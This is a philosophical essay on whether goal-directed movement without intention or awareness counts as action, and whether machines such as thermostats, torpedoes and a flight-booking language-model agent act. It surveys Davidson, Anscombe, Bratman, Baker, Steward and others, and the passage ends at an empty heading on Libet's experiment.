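# Can purposeful movement without consciousness or intention be action? Delimiting action in machines

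## Movements, actions and agents: what the question asks

In philosophy, an action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to it or in it. Someone who raises an arm to greet a friend has acted, but someone whose arm goes up in a spasm has not. Luca Ferrero (2008) points out in *Action* that an onlooker might be unable to tell the two movements apart. Philosophers of action try to explain the difference, mostly for healthy adult human beings. Machines make the task harder. A thermostat switches the heating on, a torpedo turns after a ship, and a program books a flight. These movements serve goals, yet it is doubtful that anything in the machine intends them or is aware of them. The question is whether such movements can be actions.

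Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the underlying problem its best-known form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. His hints are mostly about what is missing from the experience, and he suggested that voluntary movement is marked by "the absence of surprise". People do not wait for their arms to rise as they wait for a pounding heart to calm down. When the clock strikes, a man who has decided to pull a bell at five o'clock pulls it, rather than finding that his arm is making the movement. What is left over is not a wish, since people who raise an arm do not normally wish that it would go up. Nor is it usually an effort, since without an obstacle there is nothing to try.

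That mark works fairly well for people but is of little use for a thermostat, which is surprised neither by its own switching nor by being struck.

Many philosophers have taken Wittgenstein to be asking what must be added to a bodily movement to make it an action. For example, what does raising an arm in greeting have that is missing when someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm goes up? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* traces the usual answers from the desires and acts of will of early modern writers to the intentions of recent ones. Most current theories start from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tied action to intention. Both this reading of Wittgenstein and its assumption that an action divides into a bodily movement and something added are contested. The dispute affects how to investigate whether a machine acts. If action does require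 something added, an investigator could in principle open the machine and look for it. Otherwise, the investigator has to begin with the whole machine and ask whether it is the sort of thing that acts.

### Movement, activity and purpose

A movement is any change that a body or device undergoes or produces. For software, any output counts as a movement, including text on a screen or a command to another program. Stephen Butterfill, in the lecture notes *Philosophical Theories of Action*, says that rocks, people, plants, continental plates and bacteria move for so many different reasons that a general theory of why things move would make no sense. Anyone who wants to explain why people act therefore needs a principled way to distinguish actions from other movements.

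The way a movement looks does not determine whether it is an action. In Butterfill's example, one person trips and falls down a flight of stairs. Buster, who has noticed how much sympathy this attracts, then throws himself down the stairs so expertly that it looks like another accident. Only Buster's fall is an action. The verb "do" does not reliably pick out actions either. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* lists coughing, sneezing, blinking, blushing and thrashing about in a seizure as things a person has in some minimal sense done, although the person is usually passive throughout.

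"Active" and "passive" come closer, but the words have several uses. In a thin sense, fire is active with respect to the log it burns, and acids and planets "act" too. Ferrero takes such talk to refer only to their characteristic causal powers. If having such powers were enough for agency, there would be agents virtually everywhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes. Another use concerns energy. *The Teleological Mechanism*, an online summary of a 1943 classification of behaviour, counts a system as active if it supplies the energy for its own output and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a rock that changes only when something heats it. By this test a wound clock is active. The result also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, because a plant lives on sunlight but moves on energy it has stored.

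Neither use captures the contrast between the greeting and the spasm. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird are active in a further sense, in which fire is not, and this is the sense that matters for action. An agent is a thing that can be active in this sense, that is, a thing that can act. Many philosophers reserve the word for beings that act intentionally, but as defined here it does not imply intention, consciousness or responsibility.

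Purposeful movement is movement directed at a goal, whether or not anyone intends it or is aware of it. For example, a person's fingers may fidget, unnoticed, until they have let go of a sweet wrapper. A sunflower follows the sun, and a bacterium changes course as the concentration of glucose around it changes. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that purposive action comes in two kinds that need different explanations, one that people perform because they are aware of reasons for it and one that they perform without such awareness.

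The question is whether the difference between doing something and undergoing it is the same in a person, a spider and a machine. Calling every purposeful movement an action "in a weak sense", roughly as the earlier encyclopedia entry describes the fidgeting fingers, does little to answer it. Harry Frankfurt held that the difference is the same for people and spiders, a claim that *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* sets out step by step. Extending that claim to machines is a further step.

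### Can the system act at all?

Hong Yu Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two problems that philosophers have seldom kept apart. The problem of action is to say when a system's behaviour is an exercise of its agency and when it merely happens to the system. The problem of agenthood is to say whether the system can act at all. If it cannot, none of its behaviour is an exercise of agency, and the problem of action does not arise.

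Philosophers could ignore agenthood as long as they wrote about healthy adults, because nobody seriously questioned that healthy adults are agents. They could go straight to comparing a hand that someone raises with a hand that jerks upwards because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. Infants and animals made agenthood harder to take for granted. Whether machines are agents is itself in dispute, so anyone who starts by listing a machine's "actions" assumes what they need to show. Wong finds this assumption in the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions but doesn't defend the idea that artificial systems are agents.

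A machine can have something like active and passive episodes without being an agent. Wong contrasts an output that an artificial system produces through learning with one that results from a glitch in the circuit. An engineer would care about that difference, but it does not show that the learned output is active in any substantial sense. A clock's hands may turn because the spring drives them or because a child pushes them, and nobody concludes that the clock acts when left alone. Any device with a normal way of working allows a distinction between working normally and being interfered with, so the distinction cannot by itself make the device an agent.

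Wong acknowledges that deciding whether a system is an agent requires some idea of which of its movements would count as actions, at least for a good part of what it normally does. The problem of action presupposes agenthood, but the evidence for agenthood has to come largely from behaviour and the mechanisms behind it. Wong also notes that people often feel surer that something is an agent than that a particular movement of it is an action. This is true of dogs and cats. It is unclear whether such confidence deserves much weight in the case of machines.

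People once saw lightning as an act of Zeus, meant to punish someone. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses this example to show how the range of supposed actions has shrunk as science explained more events without reference to goals. It also proposes that people still attribute actions to animals because the mechanisms inside animals are complex and opaque. If so, readiness to say that a machine acts may partly reflect ignorance of how it works. That would not make the attribution false. People still regard animals as agents even where biologists understand their mechanisms rather well.

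### What produces a movement, and whose goal it serves

People who deny that machines act tend to say either that a machine only follows its program, which concerns what produces the movement, or that it only does what we built it to do, which concerns whose goal the movement serves. These reasons sound alike and are often treated as one, but they need separate replies.

A movement may come from a conscious choice, an intention the mover is unaware of, or a control mechanism. It may also come from something irrelevant to action, such as a spasm or a gust of wind. If the movement has a goal, that goal may belong to the mover or to someone else, such as a designer, owner or user.

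A movement can serve a different person's goal while its source stays the same. At an auction, a bidder raises her arm because she wants a painting. At the next lot she raises it again, just as deliberately, for a client listening on the telephone. She no doubt has a goal of her own the second time, perhaps a fee, but the client wants the picture. Both bids are plainly actions. The source can also differ while the goal stays the same. When a room darkens, a reader's pupils widen, which helps her see. She may also get up and turn on a lamp. Both movements help her see, but a local mechanism in the eye produces the first and a conscious choice produces the second. We therefore cannot infer what produced a movement from whose goal it serves, or whose goal it serves from what produced it.

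Definitions of machine agency can cover both how a movement comes about and whose goal it serves, without distinguishing the two. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defines intent as the selection of one course of action, among possible alternatives, whose outcome satisfies certain constraints. This concerns how behaviour comes about, and on a generous reading even a device with two settings qualifies. A footnote adds that in elementary machines intent is only a proxy for some human's intent, which concerns the owner of the goal. Both statements may be true of one machine. Wong quotes a similar definition from Pär Ågerfalk, for whom digital agency is the capability of machines to act autonomously but on behalf of people and institutions. "Autonomously" concerns the source of the movement, and "on behalf of" concerns the goal. Wong points out that if machine agency does depend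 on human agency in this way, we still need to explain what machine agency is.

### Eight test cases

Any proposed mark of action must let us decide whether a particular movement is an action. The following eight movements are useful test cases because they differ in what produces them, whose goals they serve, or both.

- The raised arm. A person lifts an arm to greet a friend, by choice and for a goal of her own. If anything is an action, this is.
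- The knee-jerk. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap and the lower leg kicks. The patient could have kicked on purpose, but in this case the kick is a reflex.
- The widening pupil. When the light fades, a mechanism in the body enlarges the pupil and more light gets in. Ferrero's way of putting it is that a local mechanism guides this change and the agent as a whole does not.
- The spider crossing a table. The spider controls the movements of its legs, and they take it from one place to another. A draught could carry the same spider along the same path.
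- The thermostat. It closes a circuit when the room is too cold and breaks it when the room is warm enough. Someone else chose the temperature.
- The homing torpedo. It detects signals from a ship and keeps correcting its course towards them. The crew that fired it wants the ship sunk.
- The clock. A spring or battery turns the hands at a steady rate, for the benefit of people who want to know the time. An ordinary clock has no means of checking whether it is right.
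- The language-model agent. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and a language-model agent is such a model running inside software that lets it take many steps and operate tools. A user asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday; the system searches, compares fares, fills in the airline's form and pays.

Some of the comparisons isolate a single feature. The clock and the thermostat both serve people's goals, but only the thermostat responds to the temperature of the room. The thermostat and the pupil both regulate something by a simple mechanism, but the pupil is part of a living body and helps it see. The language-model agent is harder to classify. Its movements are strings of text that the surrounding software turns into searches and payments. The person who asked for the flight may not know which steps led to the booking.

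### What turns on the answer

Whether a program acts affects whether it can show intelligence, although Wong describes a kind of sceptic who thinks the question is only one of phrasing. For this sceptic, people say that a program books flights just as they say that detergent cleans stains or that a volcano destroys a village, and nothing further follows. *Living Together* (2017) treats intelligence as primarily a property of actions, given a goal and a context, so that some actions are more intelligent than others. If intelligence is shown in action, a thing that never acts cannot show it, however useful its output. A traveller who admires the clever route a booking program found, but insists that the program did nothing, must credit the cleverness to someone else, presumably the people who built it.

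## Intention as the mark of action

Most philosophers who try to distinguish actions from other movements appeal to intention. An intention is a state of being set on doing something. It settles what a person will do, and the person can cite it as a reason. Not every action is intentional, however. A guest who reaches for the salt and accidentally knocks over a vase has still broken the vase. Philosophers therefore usually propose that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the standard conception of action. It is distinct from the standard theory, which explains what makes an action intentional by its causes in the agent's mind.

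### Intentional under some description

*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints two papers that did much to establish this conception, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) and "Agency" (1971). "Agency" compares three ways a person may spill coffee: by tipping the cup to spill the coffee, by tipping it to spill what the person believes is tea, or because somebody else jiggles the person's hand. The person spills the coffee in all three cases, but the spill is the person's action only in the first two. In the second case, the person does not intentionally spill coffee but does intentionally spill whatever is in the cup, and these are the same event. In the third case, the spill is not something the person did intentionally under any description.

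The same reasoning applies to more distant unintended results. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler, since he had no reason to do that. The same action can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, but whether an event is an action at all does not depend on how it is described. Alvin Goldman held instead that the man performs several actions, some of which "generate" others, but on his view too, alerting the prowler is something the man did.

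Mistakes fit the pattern too. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, although one can pretend to. Misreading is still an action, because the person is reading the sign and trying to get it right. On this view, a pocket calculator with a faulty chip does not miscalculate when it displays the wrong sum, because it is not trying to get the sum right.

Once a person has done one thing intentionally, we can count each consequence as something else the person did. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch or squeeze the description of what someone did to include more or fewer of the results. In one of Davidson's examples, a naval officer presses a button to summon a steward with a cup of tea. The button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, so the officer has sunk the *Bismarck*. If a wave had thrown him against the same button, the ship would still have sunk, but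 he would not have been the agent. Davidson holds that the accordion effect applies only to agents. A batter who hits a ball through a window has broken the window. The ball has also broken it, but only in the sense that its motion caused the breakage.

On this conception, the raised arm is an action, but the knee-jerk and the widening pupil are not. The conception also appears to exclude the movements of the clock, the thermostat and the homing torpedo, since nothing in these devices intends anything under any description. It treats their movements as consequences of what people do. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." The crew sinks the ship by firing the torpedo, and the torpedo's turns are part of how the firing led to the sinking.

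By the same reasoning, a traveller who asks a language-model agent for a flight to Lisbon has booked a flight by typing a sentence, but a footnote in "Agency" suggests that this may not follow. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally, nobody would conclude that Jones shot Clifford, and it is unclear whether Jones killed him. A second agent in the chain makes it harder to attribute the result to the first. How readily we can say that the traveller booked the flight may therefore depend on whether the program is an agent, so the accordion effect cannot show that it is not one.

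### The right causes in the right way

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" argues that doing something for a reason makes the action intentional. Davidson calls the basic kind of reason a primary reason. It consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. A cook who adds sage to a stew wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will improve it. He need not think about any of this, as long as he has attitudes from which, given time and awareness of them, he could have reasoned that adding sage was desirable.

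A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that the barber sells it. Either desire would make sense of the visit, but only the desire for a haircut explains it. Davidson's account of the difference is that the desire for a haircut, together with the matching belief, caused Larry to go. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein had argued that reasons make an action intelligible without causing it. They then owed an account of what "because" means in "he went because he wanted a haircut". Adding the causal claim gives the standard theory, in one formula:

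*A movement is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way.*

The right mental states are those that make the movement reasonable from the agent's point of view. Davidson listed beliefs and desires, and most later versions add an intention that comes between them and the movement.

He also raised the best-known problem for the formula. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They would have made letting go reasonable from his point of view, and they caused his hands to open. Yet he did not choose to let go or do it intentionally; his hands opened much as they might have in a spasm.

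The climber meets every condition in the formula except "in the right way", so only that condition can distinguish letting go from losing one's grip. Explaining it by saying that the climber must control his hands, or must let go himself, would be circular, because control and doing are what the theory is supposed to explain. Adding another mental state does not help either. Even if the belief and the want first produced a further want, to loosen his hold, that want could also make him so nervous that he lost his grip. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way, although he still believed that reasons cause actions.

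Deviant causes can also arise outside the body. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man has certainly acted, but it is doubtful whether he killed his enemy intentionally. Many philosophers reply that a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent planned, and this man did not plan the stampede. The climber's case is harder to answer this way, because if he had planned to get rid of the other man by opening his hands, events would have matched his plan exactly.

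Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith offer more promising replies, based on how the movement would have varied if circumstances had been different. Someone who lets go on purpose will work his fingers loose if the rope is sticky. If he notices that a safety latch still fastens the rope to his hips, he will try to unfasten it. The unnerved climber's hands would have opened in the same way regardless. These replies set a requirement for what happens during the movement as well as for what came before it. Harry Frankfurt went further and made guidance during the movement the mark of action, without requiring that an intention cause the movement.

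A homing torpedo changes course when the ship does, so it has something like the sensitivity that the climber's hands lack, but unlike the climber it has no desires or beliefs. The standard theory counts neither case as action, because it requires the movement to be sensitive to what the agent wants and believes. None of the replies has won general agreement. An engineer who built a machine with genuine beliefs and desires, and connected them to its motors, still could not tell from the theory which connections made the machine's movements actions.

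### The argument against machine action

The standard theory suggests a short argument that machines do not act:

1. Anything that acts has intentions.
2. Anything that has intentions has beliefs, desires and reasons for what it does.
3. Machines have no beliefs, desires or reasons.
4. Therefore, machines do not act.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Baker (1981) gave a related argument with a different middle step. She held that an agent must be able to formulate intentions, that this requires a first-person perspective, and that machines lack one. She concluded that machines have no intentions and therefore cannot lie, make promises, ask questions or even try to avoid mistakes.

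Baker regarded the first premise as a matter of definition, since one may define agents as beings that can form intentions. But a definition cannot show that a cat stalking a bird, or a machine, merely undergoes its own movements. The premise needs support from cases if it is to justify a conclusion about what machines can do.

### Animals, infants and absent-minded people

Davidson's views on thought make the first premise very demanding. To act intentionally is to act for a reason, which requires beliefs. He held that only a creature with language and the concept of belief can have beliefs. It follows that cats and babies have no beliefs and so do nothing intentionally. Since he also held that every action is intentional under some description, he seems committed to denying that they act at all.

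Few philosophers now accept that conclusion. Helen Steward appeals to research suggesting that children learn to regard things as agents before they learn to attribute beliefs and desires to them. She infers that people have a less demanding idea of agency, which animals satisfy. But the research is about the order in which children acquire ideas, and an early idea might be a crude one that adults are right to correct. Another argument is that children who can reason about what to do develop from babies who cannot, which is hard to understand unless the babies already act in some simpler way, reaching for things and finding out what happens. The same holds for the evolution of reasoning animals from simpler ones. This argument seems stronger because it uses action to help explain how reasoning comes about.

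If cats and babies act without intentions, the first premise is false, and a machine's lack of intentions doesn't prove that it can't act. If they act with intentions that require neither language nor the concept of belief, they are not counterexamples to the first premise, but machines have a lower standard to meet. Neither view shows that any machine acts, and explaining how children learn to reason doesn't require supposing that thermostats do.

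Adults also provide counterexamples. Kent Bach held that people perform some actions, such as scratching an itch or ducking under a flying object, too automatically or unthinkingly for them to be in any way intentional. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* argues that intention is not the mark of action, because ducking is an action and a person who ducks need not be acting on any intention. A defender of the standard conception can reply that the cook with the sage did not stop to think either, and that perhaps everyone has a standing intention to avoid flying objects. Michael Bratman thought it unclear whether such a general intention could explain why a particular catch is intentional. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and Their Actions*, agree with Bach that some human actions are not intentional under any description. They also hold that there are inanimate agents. Ducking seems to be a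 better counterexample than scratching, since a person who scratches an itch usually wants to relieve it, and this is already a simple primary reason.

### Beliefs, desires and the word "I"

Whether intentions require beliefs and desires depends on what intentions are. Davidson at first denied that they are states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, he held that talk of "the intention with which" someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of its primary reason. If that view is correct, the second premise is trivially true. He gave it up after considering people who intend to do something but never begin. A man may intend to build a squirrel house and die before picking up a hammer, so his intention cannot be a redescription of anything he did.

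Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), argued that intentions do not reduce to combinations of beliefs and desires. "We are planning creatures," he wrote, and people often settle in advance on one of several options that their beliefs and desires make equally attractive. A traveller who finds Lisbon and Porto equally appealing may still settle on Lisbon. Her beliefs and desires did not favour Lisbon, so her intention to go there appears to be something additional. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the older view, that intentions do reduce to beliefs and desires, against Bratman and other critics. Even if Bratman is right, the second premise probably survives in a weaker form. A traveller cannot plan a trip to Lisbon without some information about how to get there and something that counts in favour of going.

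Baker's requirement is stronger. Following Héctor-Neri Castañeda, she held that to intend something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". The "I" matters because no name or description can replace it. She imagined a millionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory, reads about the missing millionaire in the newspaper, and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy without believing that he himself is. No rule leads from facts about J. Johnson to the thought "that is me". Since a computer only transforms its input by rules, Baker concluded that no program could give it a first-person perspective.

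Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replies that intending does not require self-consciousness. On Davidson's account, someone who does one thing in order to do another must believe that the first will bring about the second. Such a belief can concern the agent without the agent thinking of itself as "I". A robot would then need some representation of itself, which is much easier to provide than self-consciousness. Berkich adds that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable time. This is not a strong point against Baker, who described intending as a disposition and never required people to recite their intentions. A better one comes from her own later work, which Berkich discusses. She described a dog that wants a bone, remembers where it buried the bone and digs there. The dog reasons from its own point of view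 without any concept of itself.

### Whether a machine could have an intention

The third premise is easy to believe of a clock. To test it on more capable machines, we need to know what would count as having an intention, and Bratman's work suggests defining intentions by what they do. A traveller who intends to go to Lisbon has settled where to go, so she stops comparing it with Porto. The intention then controls her conduct and guides her further planning, so she looks for a hotel in Lisbon and turns down a dinner at home that weekend. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the features a state needs to play this role: control over conduct, stability, consistency with other intentions, and coherence between ends and means. Desires do not have to be consistent, since a person can want both to be in Lisbon and to be at the dinner, and beliefs do not motivate.

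The conditions in this list don't require language or say what the state must be made of. Some researchers have looked for such states in animals. Angelica Kaufmann argues that chimpanzees plan well enough to meet Bratman's conditions. A more surprising candidate is *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* describes experiments in which a spider on top of a central pole could see a lure at the end of one of two routes. To reach the lure, the spider had to climb down to the floor, where the lure was out of sight, and then climb one of two other poles. The spiders chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one, even when this meant walking past the wrong pole or heading away from the lure at first. Information the spider took in from above therefore controlled what it did below. This is evidence of control and some stability, but it does not show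 that spiders fit one plan to another as the traveller does.

Berkich gives a similar example of a machine. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity a destination. The rovers mapped the ground, compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes, and followed the one they selected. He calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort". A thermostat doesn't do even this, because although its setting controls the heating, it never compares options or plans one step to fit another. The flight-booking program seems to come closer to forming intentions than the rovers do. It compares fares, selects one and then fills in the form for that flight. One can test whether it keeps to its selection when an equally good fare appears, and whether it avoids booking two flights that overlap.

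People who doubt that machines can act often say that a machine does only what its programmer told it to do. Berkich compares this picture of a program to a toy car steered by notches on a plastic disc. Whoever cut the notches has already decided the route. Many machines are unlike the toy. Some gather information through sensors, as if the car could detect obstacles and notch its own disc. Others learn by trial and error, or run programs written by other programs. Sensors alone prove little, since a thermostat also responds to a temperature that nobody entered in advance. Learning matters more, because it can change how the machine responds as well as what it responds to. But a machine may go beyond its programmer's instructions and still have no beliefs or desires.

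Berkich concedes that more argument is needed to show that computation can produce beliefs and desires. The functional account of intention does not provide that argument, because a state that settles a plan is an intention only if the rest of the system has something like beliefs to plan with. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer lets us predict it well, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to machines having beliefs. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that really represent the world as being a certain way. For them, whether the third premise holds is an open question for each kind of machine, and the fact that something is a machine does not settle it.

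### One kind of action among others

Defenders of the standard theory can accept that cats act. They can treat the theory as an account of one important kind of action, the intentional kind together with its unintended results, and allow that there are simpler kinds. Baker's later work moves in this direction by distinguishing the minimal agency of infants and dogs from the rational and moral agency of adults. With this concession, the first premise becomes "anything that acts *intentionally* has intentions", and the argument can establish at most that machines do not act intentionally.

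If a person's actions depend on intentions and a spider's depend on states of some other sort, there may be two different contrasts between doing and undergoing that merely resemble each other. Someone who calls both kinds "action" needs to say what they have in common, without defining it so broadly that fire and acid also act. The common feature may also be one that machines lack. One proposal for a minimal kind of agency requires a system to maintain itself through its own metabolism, which includes bacteria but excludes all present machines.

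*Solution to the Problem of Action*, a page of teaching notes, offers another candidate. It defines an action as an event that occurs because certain problems have, or appear to have, a solution. These problems are which outcomes are achievable, which means would achieve them without undue effort or loss, and when to persist or give up. The definition deliberately does not specify what sort of state solves them, so it could cover a person, a spider or a program that books flights. The notes include a warning to regard it as almost certainly incorrect. One difficulty is that it does not require the thing that moves to have solved anything. A thermostat switches because the engineers who designed it worked out in advance what it should do and when.

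## Whether action requires consciousness

Many people would say, more simply, that a thermostat does not act because it is not aware of anything. This objection is easy to confuse with the objection that a thermostat intends nothing, because a healthy adult who raises an arm usually both intends to raise it and is aware of raising it. But a person can be aware of a movement without intending it. A patient feels her knee jerk when the doctor taps it, but she did not intend the kick. *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It* (Rigato 2019) gives a case like that of Davidson's climber, in which a would-be killer's finger twitches on the trigger from nerves. She is aware of the twitch, but on Rigato's account she has not acted.

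Intention without awareness is harder to demonstrate. Davidson's cook need not think about why he adds sage, but he presumably knows that he is adding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in which John Bargh and colleagues used cues to activate the goal of doing a task accurately. The participants then pursued that goal without being aware of doing so. A sceptic can reply that such a goal is not an intention, because the participants never settled on it and could not have cited it as a reason. The result still suggests that a goal can direct what people do without their knowledge.

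"Consciousness" may mean having experiences at all, being aware of a particular movement, or being aware of one's reasons for it. A consciousness requirement can therefore apply to each movement, so that nothing counts as an action unless the mover is aware of it at the time. It can also apply to the mover, so that only a being that is sometimes conscious can act. Human examples mostly test the first version, while doubts about machines mostly concern the second, since the doubters suspect that a machine is never conscious of anything.

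### Knowing what one is doing

The strongest case for requiring some kind of awareness comes from Anscombe. She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reason, applies to it. In her example, a man moves his arms up and down to operate a pump that sends poisoned water into a house, because he wants to kill the people inside. If someone asks why he is pumping water and he sincerely answers that he was not aware of pumping any, then he is not pumping it intentionally, though he may be doing something else intentionally with his arms.

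Anscombe added that agents know what they are intentionally doing without observing it, which she called practical knowledge. A student has to look at the board to find out what the teacher is writing, but the teacher does not. Practical knowledge also differs from an onlooker's knowledge in where the mistake lies when it doesn't match what is done. If the student thinks the teacher is writing "seven" and she writes "eleven", the student is wrong. But if the teacher means to write "seven" and writes "eleven", the mistake is in her writing, because her understanding of what she is doing sets the standard that the movement has to meet.

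This suggests an argument about machines. An onlooker can describe a homing torpedo as hunting a ship or as merely turning towards a noise, but the torpedo has no view of what it is doing, whereas the man at the pump has a view that helps to determine what he is doing. Butterfill quotes Davidson's version of this idea, that when we study a mind, "the norms of the thing observed also enter". If a mover is aware of nothing, it seems to do nothing from its own point of view. Its movements may suit a purpose, but only an observer recognises this.

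Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge an agent needs. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, without any confidence that he is succeeding. Davidson said that if the man is succeeding, he is making ten copies intentionally. Defenders of Anscombe reply that if the man can check the copies and try again, he does know that he is making ten, just as a pedestrian can know that she is crossing the road before she reaches the other side. They say that if he has only one attempt, success would be too lucky to be intentional.

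The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a harder case from John Schwenkler. A man is filling a cistern, and he knows that several of the cisterns around him are broken but not which ones. His happens to be sound. He is in full control and fills it on purpose, yet he can honestly claim only that he thinks he is filling it. Davidson accepted a weaker condition, that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description that makes the action intentional. The man meets this condition because he knows that he is pumping.

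Even the weaker condition applies only to intentional action. It extends to all action only if every action is intentional under some description, and Anscombe's argument does not show that.

Practical knowledge is also different from felt experience. A woman who breaks off from a letter to make a snack is still, in a broad sense, writing a letter, and she knows it, although at that moment she has no experience of writing. People can also feel that they have acted when they have not, so the feeling does not prove that they acted. In an experiment, the psychologists Wegner and Wheatley led people to think about an action just before it occurred. These people could come to believe that they had intentionally caused the action, although the experimenters had forced it. Philosophers have criticised the general theory of the will that Wegner built on such results, but the experiment still shows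 this narrower point about the feeling of acting.

A machine without conscious experience might therefore still have something that plays the role of practical knowledge. Suppose the flight-booking program stores a plan that specifies a Friday flight, but it enters Thursday in the airline's form. Because the plan sets the standard, the mistake is in the form. The program also did not arrive at the plan by observing its own output. Whether such a plan counts as knowledge depends on what knowledge is, and the lack of conscious experience does not settle that.

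### Idle tongues, familiar roads and sleepwalkers

In *The Will*, first published in 1980, O'Shaughnessy argued that people act even while unaware of their movements, which would mean that action does not require awareness. Pears, in *The Will and the Body*, a review of the first edition, explains that O'Shaughnessy recognised a class of "sub-intentional" actions. People do these because they desire to, but without any awareness at the time and therefore without intention. For example, someone deep in thought moves her tongue around her mouth, or someone listening to music taps a foot. O'Shaughnessy thought that a very large proportion of human actions were sub-intentional, and that these actions linked human action to the actions of simpler animals.

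The woman moving her tongue has no intention to move it, no awareness of moving it and no reason she could give, but she still seems to be moving it. A dentist is not pushing it, it is not in spasm, and she can stop at once if a friend points out what she is doing. In the second edition, O'Shaughnessy (2008) retracted his theory that sub-intentional actions exist and rejected the unnoticed tongue movement as an example, but other philosophers still find such cases convincing.

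In *Animal Agency*, Helen Steward (2022) gives the example of distractedly fiddling with one's jewellery. She regards this as an action because it is due to the agent, even if the agent neither intends nor wants it. This goes further than O'Shaughnessy's original view, in which every sub-intentional act still had a desire behind it. Steward infers that being the source of a movement cannot simply mean having mental states that cause it. She suggests that an agent is something that *has* a body, rather than merely being one. She thinks having a body probably requires some mental capacities, but an agent may control its body on a particular occasion without its mental states being directly involved.

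The judgement that the woman was fiddling with her necklace does not seem to depend on whether she was aware of it. She may have been inattentive rather than unaware, dimly feeling the beads and forgetting them a second later. This is difficult to rule out, because the usual evidence that someone was unaware is her own later report, which would be the same if she had felt the beads and forgotten. But if we discovered that she had felt nothing at all, we would be surprised, and we would probably still say that she had been fiddling with the necklace.

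Rigato, by contrast, does not count absent-minded behaviour as action. When a man puts his keys down without realising it, Rigato places this in the same category as anarchic hand syndrome, a disorder in which a patient's hand carries out complex movements against her will. It may unbutton a shirt while she tries to button it with the other hand. Rigato excludes both cases because the person is unaware of a coherent movement and does not intend it.

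The comparison isn't convincing. The patient cannot stop the hand except by restraining it, whereas the man could have stopped if he had noticed the keys in his fingers. Rigato observes that absent-minded people tend to follow their usual habits: they may drop the keys in a bag but are unlikely to flush them down the toilet. Rigato also accepts that patients with an anarchic hand are troubled because they cannot control it, not because they cannot feel it. By that standard, the man with the keys is much closer to an ordinary agent than to the patient.

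Habitual driving is less controversial. A commuter arrives home with no memory of turning left at the crossroads. She did not attend to the turn or decide on it separately, but she certainly turned left. Rigato agrees, because the driver had a conscious general intention to get home and could explain the turn if asked. But Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, holds that habitual, speeded and skilled actions are often not intentional, and that people smoothly invent beliefs and desires to explain them afterwards, even when the actions are their own. Both writers count such behaviour as action. However, the commuter was awake and presumably saw the road, so her case shows only that an agent need not attend to every movement.

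A sleepwalker can get out of bed, avoid a chair and open the door without normal awareness of where she is. She may also have no intention that she could report, although it is hard to be certain that she experiences nothing. It still seems true that she opened the door. We would not say that of a sleeper whose arm slipped off the mattress and knocked the door open. We might excuse the sleepwalker if she let the cat out, but that would not show that she did nothing, because we also excuse people for things they do by accident.

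John Hyman's theory supports this judgement. According to *On Action and Integration* (2025), he counts talking in one's sleep and unconsciously adjusting one's posture as actions, along with some things people do in pathological states of mind. For Hyman, a movement belongs to the whole person, rather than just to a part such as the heart, if it results from the person's cognitive and motor systems working together. The sleepwalker's route around the chair seems to meet this condition, unlike her heartbeat. *On Action and Integration* objects that mental arithmetic is something a person does without moving, and proposes that Hyman appeal to the brain's executive functions instead. That change might make sleepwalking a harder case, since it is unclear how far those functions operate in a sleepwalker.

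These examples make it hard to maintain that every action must be conscious. They do not refute the view that only beings capable of consciousness can act, because everyone in them is conscious at other times.

### Libet's experiment

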